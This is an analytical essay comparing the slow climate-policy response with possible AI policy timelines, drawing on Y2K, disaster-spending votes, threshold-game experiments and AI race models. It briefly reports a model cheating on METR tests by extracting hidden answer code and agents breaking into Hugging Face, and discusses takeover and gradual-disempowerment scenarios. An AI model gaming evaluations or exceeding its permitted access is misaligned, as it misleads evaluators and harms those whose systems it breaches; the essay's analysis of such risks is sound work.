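Many people assumed that the warming from any particular emission would therefore arrive several decades later. Ken Caldeira, a climate scientist at the Carnegie Institution for Science, had said something similar himself before he and his colleague Katharine Ricke calculated the delay. Ricke and Caldeira (2014), in *Maximum warming occurs about one decade after a carbon dioxide emission*, combined 15 estimates of how quickly the air loses carbon dioxide, 20 of how much the planet eventually warms, and 20 of how quickly the ocean takes up heat. That gave them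 6,000 combinations. For each one they calculated the warming t years after a single release of the gas:

warming(t) = α ∫ C(τ) × W′(t − τ) dτ, from τ = 0 to τ = t

C(τ) is the amount of the gas still in the air after τ years. W′(s) is how fast the temperature is rising s years after a permanent increase in the gas, and α adjusts for the size of the release. The integral adds up the effect of the gas at every moment since the release.

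The median time to peak warming was 10.1 years, and 90 percent of the results fell between 6.6 and 30.7 years. The peak comes this early because the ocean absorbs carbon dioxide as well as heat. As the Canadian climate center PCIC (2015) explains, the ocean takes up less heat over time, which would raise the temperature, but it also keeps removing carbon dioxide from the air, which offsets the rise. Ricke and Caldeira found that 82 percent of the peak warming remained after a century. Pieter Tans, a senior US government scientist, told Climate Central (2014) that this pattern was "barely a peak" and "more like a step."

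The small but lasting effect of each year's emissions is a better explanation for why climate harm takes generations than a delay of ten years, which is too short. Ricke and Caldeira's median estimate was 0.0022°C of warming for each billion tons of carbon. The world's fuel use releases about 10 billion tons a year, enough for about 0.02°C, so 50 years at that rate would add about 1.1°C. Some damage comes more slowly than the warming. Seas keep rising for more than a century after an emission, and ice sheets can go on melting for thousands of years.

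The ten-year delay may matter more for politics than for the climate. Ricke and Caldeira point out that people who cut emissions now will probably live to benefit, but will wait longer than a typical election cycle. An American president who cut emissions on the first day in office would leave office before the full benefit arrived, even after two terms.

### How soon AI might do serious harm

AI forecasters have nothing like this calculation. They mostly predict when AI systems will be able to do a certain kind of work, and then have to guess how soon harm would follow.

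Many AI forecasts start from a chart by METR, the evaluation nonprofit. METR tests AI models on tasks, mostly in software, that people have also done. A model's time horizon is how long people took on the tasks that the model completes at a chosen success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), reports that the 80 percent horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. In METR's first version of the chart, from 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

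At that rate, a four-hour horizon would take about 13 months to reach a 40-hour working week and about three years to reach a 2,000-hour working year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described faster progress in its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. By late 2026, models in the scenario can handle software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027, tasks that take more than a year. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. The group has since revised its forecasts, though Naam says the newer ones still predict a runaway acceleration fairly soon.

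The acceleration is supposed to come from AI systems doing AI research, as I. J. Good imagined in 1965. In November 2026 METR published a study of how far this had gone at Anthropic. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the study's main finding was that capabilities were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away.

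METR had much better access for the November study than for its usual tests. It had ten working days with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and used five tasks, to examine whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research (METR, 2026). Outsiders still can't check the November study properly, because Anthropic had METR redact the analysis of what might slow the process down. Naam also cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending appears to explain much of the acceleration. If it does, the acceleration could end when the money runs out.

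The time horizons are getting harder to trust. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting such a run as a success overstates what the model can do without cheating, but counting it as a failure may understate it.

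The tasks also favor work that a computer can mark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations in one of these tasks, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A system that writes code very quickly but can't tell which experiment is worth running would still need people to direct it.

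Naam thinks the gap between AI's performance on tests and on real work is far larger than forecasters allowed for. OpenAI and Google have both published figures on how AI performs on their internal tasks. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after an adjustment in AI's favor for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes long at Google. Projections from METR's chart are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. Part of this difference comes from how task length is defined, because METR times people with general programming skill, and a specialist who knows the code may be as much as ten times faster.

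A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so at four months per doubling, the forecast would be 20 months late. Naam's more serious claim is that the real-world figure is also growing more slowly, so the gap will widen. He relies on OpenAI's data from June to October 2026, and four months of data from one company is weak evidence about the next ten years.

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who objected to estimates of extinction risk, made the best-known case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and adopting those products. Adoption is slow because organizations have to change how they work. Nearly forty years passed between Edison's first power station and clear gains in productivity from electricity, and they expect AI's large effects to take decades too. Kapoor told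 MIT Technology Review in November that he wasn't surprised by the models' weakness on METR's open-ended tasks.

This is a good argument about jobs and economic growth, but it's weaker for loss of control. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, most of them ran on a model that OpenAI had never intended to release and that no hospital or bank had to adopt first. AI research inside a few companies could also accelerate long before most firms had reorganized around the results. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a model confined to a laboratory can do little lasting damage. The July break-in, which did limited harm, is consistent with that.

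### What the dates do to the margin

If the 2023 statement on extinction is treated as the warning and an adequate AI policy takes 13 years, half the 26-year climate lag, the policy would arrive in 2036. That would be 6 years after serious harm if the harm occurs in 2030, and 14 years before it if the harm occurs in 2050.

| Policy lag from 2023 | Year of response | Margin, harm in 2030 | Margin, harm in 2050 |
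|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 2030 | 0 | +20 |
| 13 years | 2036 | −6 | +14 |
| 26 years, as for climate | 2049 | −19 | +1 |

Depending on when the harm comes, governments could move twice as fast on AI as they did on climate change and still be six years late, or move just as slowly and finish a year early. The uncertainty about when the harm will come makes more difference here than the uncertainty about the lag, so a shorter lag would not by itself ensure that policy arrives in time.

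Averaging the dates would be a mistake. Someone who thought 2030 and 2050 equally likely would get an average margin of 4 years with the 13-year lag, but would still face an even chance that the policy came too late. Having years to spare if the harm comes in 2050 doesn't help if it comes in 2030. Similarly, a median date of 2050 doesn't show that a response in 2036 is early enough, because that depends on how likely the harm is before 2036.

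The table also assumes that a rule works from the day it takes effect. An emissions cut takes about ten years to have its full effect on temperature. An AI rule could work faster, since a company can switch off a model in its own data center. But nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published.

### The Year 2000 repair

If a near deadline makes people act, the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, should be the clearest example. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year to save memory, which was expensive when they were written. On 1 January 2000, such a program might read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate a payment or stop working.

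Bob Bemer, an American computer scientist, published warnings about the Year 2000 problem in 1971 and 1979, but few people acted on them. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, dates the main repair effort to roughly 1995 to 1999. In 1996 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan commissioned a congressional study of the problem and urged President Clinton to put an aide in charge of it. In February 1997 GAO, Congress's audit office, issued a draft guide for government agencies.

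An earlier U.S. Senate report describes the order by which Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion in February 1998, less than two years before 2000. John Koskinen became the council's chair. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, testimony from that March, warned that many agencies were behind schedule and, at their current pace, would not fix all their critical systems in time. Companies were telling investors very little about Y2K, and some left it out of their financial disclosures entirely, on the grounds that it was no material threat to their business.

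Companies also had legal reasons to keep quiet. A firm that wrongly called its product ready could be sued, and competitors that shared information might violate antitrust law. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of 19 October 1998 limited companies' liability for statements made in good faith and gave them some antitrust relief. A second law, in July 1999, discouraged frivolous lawsuits over Y2K failures.

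Neither law ordered anyone to repair a computer. The committee says there was too little time to impose rules from above, except in industries such as finance that were already closely supervised. It credits its members' 35 hearings and hundreds of letters with moving the problem from technical staff to senior managers. Y2K is therefore an example of fast action but not of a fast binding rule. Governments that believed they had only two years to act on AI might well settle for persuasion too, because they would have no time to legislate.

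The United States spent about $100 billion on the Year 2000 computer repair, including about $8.5 billion from the federal government. Hundreds of failures occurred after the date change, including delayed Medicare payments, double billing by credit card companies and trouble with a spy satellite system, but none caused serious disruption.

### Was the repair necessary?

Almost nothing broke in countries that had spent much less. The committee says Italy, Spain and Russia spent less per person, and admits it found the lack of trouble abroad somewhat surprising. This suggested to skeptics that most of the American money was wasted.

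The committee explained that these countries depended less on computers and had done more repairs than anyone realized, many of them in the last two months of 1999. They could use tools and methods that Americans had already paid to develop. Multinational companies fixed their own systems and pressed their host countries to do the same. Some organizations set their clocks back, which postponed the problem, and others switched to manual operation or had extra staff ready.

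Given these explanations, the low-spending countries don't show what would have happened without repairs. The explanations also support the skeptics in part, because they imply that cheap, late repairs worked better than experts had expected. Some estimates of the danger were also far too high. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3 percent of the chips built into machinery to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the expected rate at 0.001 percent, 2,000 to 3,000 times lower.

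The committee had spent two years demanding the repairs, so it was unlikely to call them unnecessary. But there's other evidence that the fault was real. The earlier U.S. Senate report cites an industry association's claim that about half of America's major corporations had already had some Y2K disruption by March 1998. The association represented technology companies, some of which sold repairs, so that figure also warrants some caution. The most reasonable reading is that the problem needed fixing and that the United States could probably have fixed it for less, though nobody could have known in 1998 how much less.

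### A near date and an agreed date

Y2K had a deadline that was both near and beyond dispute, and the two may have had different effects.

The date was just as certain in 1971, when Bemer first warned of the problem, but that evidently wasn't enough to prompt action while the date was far away. The Disclosure Act came 27 years after his warning and two years after Moynihan's study. By comparison, the climate lag from the Charney report to Kyoto was 26 years.

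Governments changed quickly as 2000 approached. About 120 countries sent delegates to the first UN meeting on Y2K in December 1998, and Koskinen guessed that half of the delegates didn't know why they were there. More than 170 countries sent delegates to the second meeting six months later, and nearly all of them had a serious national program by then.

The agreed date helped in other ways. No company could dispute it or ask for more research to confirm it. Banks, power companies and telephone companies all had the same deadline, so they could check one another's progress. Engineers could also set a clock forward to see what failed. In 1999 the US Navy rehearsed a date change during exercises at sea.

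Flood protection is an example of preparing for harm that has no agreed date. A hurricane in 1965 led the federal government to start improving the levees around New Orleans (Healy and Malhotra 2009, *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*). Everyone knew another big storm would come, but not when. The completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005.

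AI is more like the levees. The forecasts range from a few years to several decades, and forecasters rightly move their dates as new evidence arrives. An official who wants to wait can always choose a later forecast. If one of the early dates passes without disaster, people will probably cite it as a reason to ignore the next. The Year 2000 case therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that people act when a deadline is both near and agreed. The deadline for AI may be near, but it is not agreed.

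Y2K was also easier to address because the organizations that had to make the repairs benefited from them directly. A bank that ignored the problem would have damaged its own accounts, whereas an AI company that slows down to be safe mostly protects other people.

### Would voters reward early action?

Politicians who adopt climate policy have to spend money now for benefits that arrive after they've left office. If AI did serious harm within three years, the officials who had ignored the warnings could still be in power, so they might act to avoid blame. Healy and Malhotra's study bears on these incentives because it measured how American voters responded to spending before and after natural disasters.

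They compared federal spending in American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief meant money paid after a disaster, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness meant money spent beforehand, on flood control for example. In simplified form, their model was

vote share = county effect + year effect + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote share

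where vote share is the percentage that the president's party received in a county. The county effect removes lasting differences between places, and the year effect removes whatever moved the whole country, such as the economy. They measured spending over the three years before each election, as the logarithm of dollars per person plus one.

Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. In a version of the model that also controlled for earlier preparedness spending, β₂, the coefficient on relief, was 0.454. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person would therefore gain the party 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 percentage points there. Each extra vote cost an estimated $27,000 in relief. The coefficient on preparedness was −0.136, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

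Yet preparedness was the better use of money. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single election cycle and about $15 in total. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Voters gave no measurable reward for preparedness spending, even though about 45 percent of the money went to projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so the president who funded them could have claimed the credit. Disaster damage had a negative estimated effect on the vote for the president's party, but it was too small to distinguish from zero. A president who neglected prevention could therefore lose little support when disaster struck and then gain votes by sending relief money.

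Voters rewarded relief paid to individuals but not relief that went to whole communities, such as grants for clearing debris. Most AI safety policy would help everyone a little without paying anyone directly, and when it works, voters don't see the harm it prevented. This evidence suggests that politicians would gain very little support from such policy, even if the harm is expected before the next election.

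The comparison has limits. Preparedness spending came to only about a dollar per person over three years, and many voters may never have noticed it. AI rules needn't cost taxpayers much, and people might judge a president differently after a catastrophe than after a flood. Healy and Malhotra also mention Project Impact, a program that gave 57 communities grants to prepare for disasters and involved local businesses and leaders. From 1996 to 2000, the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 percent higher in those communities' counties than elsewhere, although Healy and Malhotra couldn't rule out other causes.

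Y2K was an exception. Before anything serious had gone wrong, Congress appropriated $3.35 billion in emergency money for the repair, more than 15 times what the government spent on natural disaster preparedness in an average year. The known date may explain this, because everyone would have been watching in January 2000 to see what failed and would have known whom to blame.

Without such a date, politicians often need a disaster to get support for prevention, and the support may not last. In late 2006, a little over a year after Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. In mid-2008, a similar survey asked voters for their single top concern, and only 2 percent named hurricane protection.

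## Threshold or cumulative harm: experiments on groups facing a shared loss

To calculate a margin, we need a year in which serious harm arrives, as it does in a sudden disaster. Warming has no such year because it does some damage at 1°C and more at 1.5°C or 2°C, so a late climate policy still prevents the damage that hasn't happened yet. An AI policy that arrives a year after a system has escaped control might prevent nothing.

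### Two models of harm

Cumulative harm grows roughly in proportion to the total amount of the harmful activity. The IPCC's sixth assessment, from 2021, found that global temperature rises almost linearly with the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. Its best estimate is 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tons, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. Avoiding 500 billion tons, about 13 years of the world's emissions from fuel use at the current rate, would prevent about 0.2°C of warming, whether the cuts began in 1995 or in 2035. Governments that delay can't undo the warming they have already caused, but each further ton they avoid still prevents as much warming as it would have earlier. It may prevent more damage, since going from 2.9 to 3°C probably does more harm than going from 0.9 to 1°C.

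Threshold harm stays small until some level is passed and is then very large. A simple model for AI has six developers, each with a probability p of building a system that crosses a disastrous threshold. One crossing is enough to cause the disaster. If the developers' chances are independent, the probability that none of them crosses is (1 − p)⁶, and so

total risk = 1 − (1 − p)⁶

The number of developers and the values of p are only illustrative. The table gives the total risk as a regulator stops the developers one by one.

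| Developers still running | Total risk if p = 5% | Total risk if p = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 26.5% | 98.4% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 96.9% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 93.8% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 75% |
| 1 | 5% | 50% |

When p is 5 percent, stopping one developer removes about 15 percent of the total risk. When p is 50 percent, it removes less than 2 percent, and most of the benefit comes from stopping the last two. Partial action can therefore still help when harm has a threshold. If each developer is fairly unlikely to cause a disaster, stopping any one of them helps by a similar amount, much as avoiding any ton of carbon dioxide does. People who think every developer is very dangerous have the least reason to settle for a rule that covers only some of them.

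Halving p from 50 to 25 percent for all six developers lowers the total risk from 98.4 to 82.2 percent, about ten times the reduction from shutting down one of them.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. Developers use similar methods and hire one another's staff, so they could all make the same mistake. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) warn in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that safety failures may be connected when many systems rely on the same underlying models. In the extreme case, where either all six developers would cross the threshold or none would, the total risk is p and stopping one developer does not reduce it. The model also ignores how the other developers would react. They might slow down because they had one fewer rival, or they might take over its customers and speed up.

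Acting late can do far more damage under threshold harm than under cumulative harm. But a threshold might also make governments act sooner, because nobody gains if it is crossed. Governments have rarely faced a known threshold together, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which students play games for money.

### Ten rounds to save €120

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared climate account. If the account reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left, and the money in the account paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing everything they had kept, depending on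 the group.

A fair share was €2 a round, which left each player with €20. With a 90 percent risk, a player in a group that gave nothing would keep €4 on average, so paying was the better deal, but only five of the ten groups reached the target. With a 50 percent risk, giving nothing also left a player with €20 on average, and one group in ten succeeded. With a 10 percent risk, giving nothing left a player with €36 on average, and no group succeeded.

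The size of the risk clearly mattered, but half the groups still failed when the risk was high and they knew the exact target. Members could see what the others had paid but couldn't discuss what anyone would do next.

### When a known threshold helps

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let players communicate before making their choices. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and divided them into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. The chips stood for cuts in emissions, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, each player proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding.

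Without the €15 loss, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone contributed. A cheap chip costs the buyer €0.10 and pays back only €0.05, while the group as a whole gets €0.50.

The known threshold makes it worthwhile for each player to contribute as long as the others do. Suppose nine players buy 15 chips each, making 135. The tenth can buy the last 15 for €6 and avoid losing €15. Economists call this a coordination game. Buying nothing is still sensible for a player who expects nobody else to buy, so the players need some reason to trust each other, and the pledges helped to provide it. Eight of the ten groups reached 150 chips. In each of the two that failed, one person bought far fewer chips than promised.

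In another version, the players knew only that the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Once a group has 100 chips, each further chip lowers the probability of disaster by one percentage point. This reduction is worth €0.15 to each player, and the usual €0.05 payment brings the benefit to €0.20. Once everyone has bought the cheap chips, the next one costs €1, so its buyer loses €0.80, although the chip is worth €2 to the group. No single chip is decisive any more, and the game is again a prisoner's dilemma.

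The groups with an uncertain threshold proposed targets averaging 166 chips but bought only 77 on average. Nine of the ten had no chance of avoiding the loss, and the other had a 7 percent chance. Barrett and Dannenberg also kept the threshold at 150 and made the size of the loss uncertain, between €10 and €20. All ten of those groups succeeded.

This could explain why governments adopted a 2°C limit in 2009 and then pledged too little to meet it. A shared limit is easy to propose, but if nobody believes that disaster begins exactly there, each government can assume that its own emissions won't trigger it. Governments had plenty of other reasons to pledge little, though, so the experiment doesn't prove that this is why they did.

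### How much uncertainty is too much?

The players' incentives also determine how much uncertainty about the threshold a group should be able to tolerate. If the threshold lies within a range w chips wide, leaving out one expensive chip raises the probability of disaster by 1/w. That costs the player €15/w on average and saves €0.95, after subtracting the lost €0.05 payment. Paying is worthwhile only if 15/w is at least 0.95, so w can be at most 15.8 chips.

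Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with 500 students, again in groups of ten.

| Range for the threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
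| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Groups went from succeeding to failing roughly where the theory predicted. With a range of 145 to 155, even the six groups that weren't certain to succeed had at least a 30 percent chance. With a range of 140 to 160, every group failed. The results for the exact threshold and the widest range match the 2012 figures, so they probably come from the same groups and shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

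Countries would probably get better information about a real threshold after years of contributing too little. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this situation with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Groups of six played ten rounds, as in Milinski's game, and players made pledges before rounds 1 and 6. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and at round 6 some of them unexpectedly received a narrower range.

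| What the groups knew | Average total | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119.0 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101.4 | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 at round 6 | $109.4 | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 at round 6 | $124.2 | 70% |

A precise warning halfway through raised contributions, and a vague one made no reliable difference. But $120 was only the middle of the narrowed range, and just 20 percent of the groups with the precise warning contributed the $132 that would have made them safe. With only ten groups in each condition, the difference between 70 and 30 percent could also be chance, although the rise in contributions after the precise warning was statistically clear.

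Uncertainty did less damage here than in Magdeburg. Groups that never learned where the threshold was still gave $101 on average. An uncertain threshold may also be better than none. Hurlstone and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people gave more when the threshold was uncertain than when there was none.

### Students, states and companies

These games are most useful for showing how an incentive works. If groups of students with equal money and a simple choice can't cooperate when the threshold is uncertain, ministers seem unlikely to find it easier. But it would be a mistake to apply the games' success rates to real negotiations.

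Governments differ in wealth and in how much they stand to lose, and they answer to voters. Researchers have built some of these complications into experiments. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* used Milinski's game but started players with between €20 and €60, and the poorer players contributed more than their share. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, a study of 630 German students, some groups elected representatives to play for them. Voters tended to choose selfish representatives, and the fairer players made up most of what the selfish ones held back.

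AI companies are even less like the students. A player in Magdeburg could gain a few euros by holding back, whereas a company that ignores a danger might capture a huge market. States, unlike the students, can also punish each other between decisions.

Still, in theory, the larger the loss groups expect relative to what they must give up to avoid it, the less precisely they need to know the threshold to cooperate. The tolerable width of the range is the loss divided by €0.95, so a loss of €150 instead of €15 would allow a range of about 158 chips. If governments believed that crossing the AI threshold meant extinction, they might cooperate with only a rough idea of where it was. The dispute over how seriously to take the danger would still matter, because a government that doubts the loss will see no reason to hold back.

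### Models of an AI race

Economists and philosophers have recently begun building these ideas into models of AI competition. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two companies that can each develop at any speed from zero to full. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at a steady speed g, slower than full speed. The companies face no danger while both are at or below the threshold. Once the leader is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits.

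A company's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. If λ measures how dangerous racing is, in disasters per unit of time, the result depends on two cutoffs:

- When λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race, and an agreement to keep pace with safety research would not hold.
- When λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and keeping pace are stable.
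- When λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace is stable and racing by both is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At λ = 0.9, both companies would prefer to keep pace, but neither can achieve that by slowing down alone. A company that expects its rival to race regardless would only give up its lead by slowing down. The players in Magdeburg faced a similar problem of trust when they knew the threshold.

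Secrecy makes keeping pace harder, because a cheater that hides new models can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range of λ, cooperation then holds only if the delay before release is short enough. Faster safety research makes cooperation easier, because racing offers less of an advantage over keeping pace.

The model assumes that both companies always know where the safety threshold is. The experiments suggest that this assumption matters a lot, and it's the hardest one to meet for AI. Fudenberg and Koh's result is still useful because people often claim that self-interested companies are bound to race, and it shows that they could cooperate if they knew the threshold.

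Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar conclusion about states. Each of two states either races to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, or pauses. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the states expect a catastrophe to do little harm compared with the benefit of winning, both race. When they expect more harm, each would pause if it trusted the other to do so, and when they expect still more, both pause even without that trust. In another case, the leading state pauses while its rival sees a chance to overtake it.

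In this model, states pause in more situations when they aren't sure that anyone can build superintelligence, because they have less to gain from racing. That doesn't contradict the chip experiments, where the uncertainty was about the threshold and gave each player an excuse to go a little further. The paper hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Its results also depend on how states value a catastrophe, which nobody has measured.

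People don't always behave as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately, but they raised the risk that the winner would suffer a setback. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

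Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent didn't measurably change how often people chose the unsafe option, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. They were more likely to choose it just after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to make them more likely to choose it, though that result was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned these tests in advance. The setback affected only the winner, so the game doesn't show how people would treat a disaster that hurts both sides. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested language models in the same race and found that they tended to follow extreme policies, which makes them a poor substitute for human players.

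### One round or many?

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a post on a personal blog, argues that cooperation gets easier with time on climate but may not on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. Countries make small climate decisions over decades, so they can punish those that cheat and respond to visible damage. The damage also reduces what a cheater gains. In the most pessimistic version of an AI race, the winner takes everything in one round, and neither side can see how close the other is to AGI or how careless it has been.

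The post is too hopeful about climate change. Governments have met almost every year since 1995, and carbon dioxide is still rising. Repetition alone didn't help in the Australian experiment either. Contributions fell over the ten rounds in groups that never learned more about the threshold, while a precise warning raised them in other groups.

AI also offers more repetition than the post claims. Companies release new models every few months and watch what their rivals do. Some of the damage is visible too, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Until some company crosses a disastrous threshold, each release or accident is a round that everyone can learn from.

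If a company crosses the threshold, nobody can play that round again. Anna Dreber, a researcher at Harvard, told IPS that the groups that failed in Milinski's game could have learned from it if they had played again. A player who loses €40 can still do that. The comparison with climate change is therefore weakest for a permanent loss of control and much stronger for the smaller accidents that might come before it. Governments could learn from those accidents if they happened soon enough and companies reported them.

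As the post itself notes, if racing makes a company likely to lose control of what it builds, winning brings no real prize, and each side has a selfish reason to hold back. Roussel and colleagues get the same result by increasing the losses from a catastrophe. Evidence that developers can't control their systems could therefore change what governments want, even if there is only one round.

### Climate thresholds and gradual AI harm

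The contrast between cumulative climate harm and sudden AI harm is partly wrong on both sides.

Temperature rises in a straight line with emissions, but ice sheets and ocean currents may have tipping points, beyond which a change continues even if the warming stops. In a 2022 paper in *Science*, David Armstrong McKay and colleagues put the threshold for the collapse of the Greenland ice sheet at about 1.5°C of warming, with a range of 0.8 to 3°C. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the critical level of carbon dioxide for the large polar ice sheets is between 350 and 550 parts per million. This year's peak of about 432 is well inside that range, so the world may already have crossed the threshold.

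Governments have known about possible climate thresholds for decades without acting quickly, which is evidence that a threshold isn't enough to shorten the lag. The experiments suggest that this is because the estimated ranges for these thresholds are wide. Greenland's ice would also take many centuries to melt, so most of the harm would be far off even after the threshold was crossed. A sudden loss of control of AI could be much faster, which might make governments take an uncertain AI threshold more seriously than an uncertain climate one.

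AI can also cause harm gradually. Each additional case of fraud hurts someone, and a law that stops half of these cases is useful whenever it passes. Some researchers think gradual harm could also end in catastrophe. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes a decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from an accumulation of smaller harms. Manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption could weaken institutions until a shock they would once have survived makes them collapse. The causes build up slowly, but the collapse still has a threshold, and it may be harder to find than one tied to a single model's abilities.

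Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), describe a decline that might happen without a collapse. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, institutions need people less, and people gradually lose influence over them, even if no AI system rebels. Each step might look profitable and harmless, and a country or company that refused to take it would fall behind its competitors.

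This argument is still mostly reasoning about incentives. People might use their votes to protect their interests while they still have power, as workers did during earlier industrial changes. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI policy could be slow for much the same reasons as climate policy, because there is no single moment when waiting becomes obviously unacceptable. Late action would still do some good, but less each year, since people would have less power left to act. Kolt and colleagues also argue that when failures spread through a system, as in an epidemic, strong measures can be easier to justify early, on poor information, than later, when the information is good but the measures no longer work.

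### Thresholds that companies set

AI companies have tried to make the danger threshold visible by naming capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels, High and Critical. In computer security, a model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help. Critical models require safeguards during development as well as after release.

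In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in computer security for the first time, as a precaution. Reuters reported in August that the company said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the higher Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named it the company's first Critical model, and two days later OpenAI began releasing it to selected customers. According to Axios, only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

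Crossing the threshold led OpenAI to restrict access and, before the release, to pause some training and internal work, but it still released the model. OpenAI had designed the threshold to trigger extra safeguards, so anyone who expected a limit the company wouldn't exceed had misunderstood it.

Anthropic originally promised in its policy to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

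That condition makes sense in the race models, where a company that is ahead can sometimes wait without losing, while a company that isn't ahead expects to lose if it waits. But several companies could each decide that their lead was too small, and none would pause. Anthropic might reply that a pause by one careful company would only leave the work to less careful ones. When p is high in the six-developer model, stopping one developer removes very little risk, so this is a reasonable objection to pausing alone, and also a reason to want a rule that applies to everyone.

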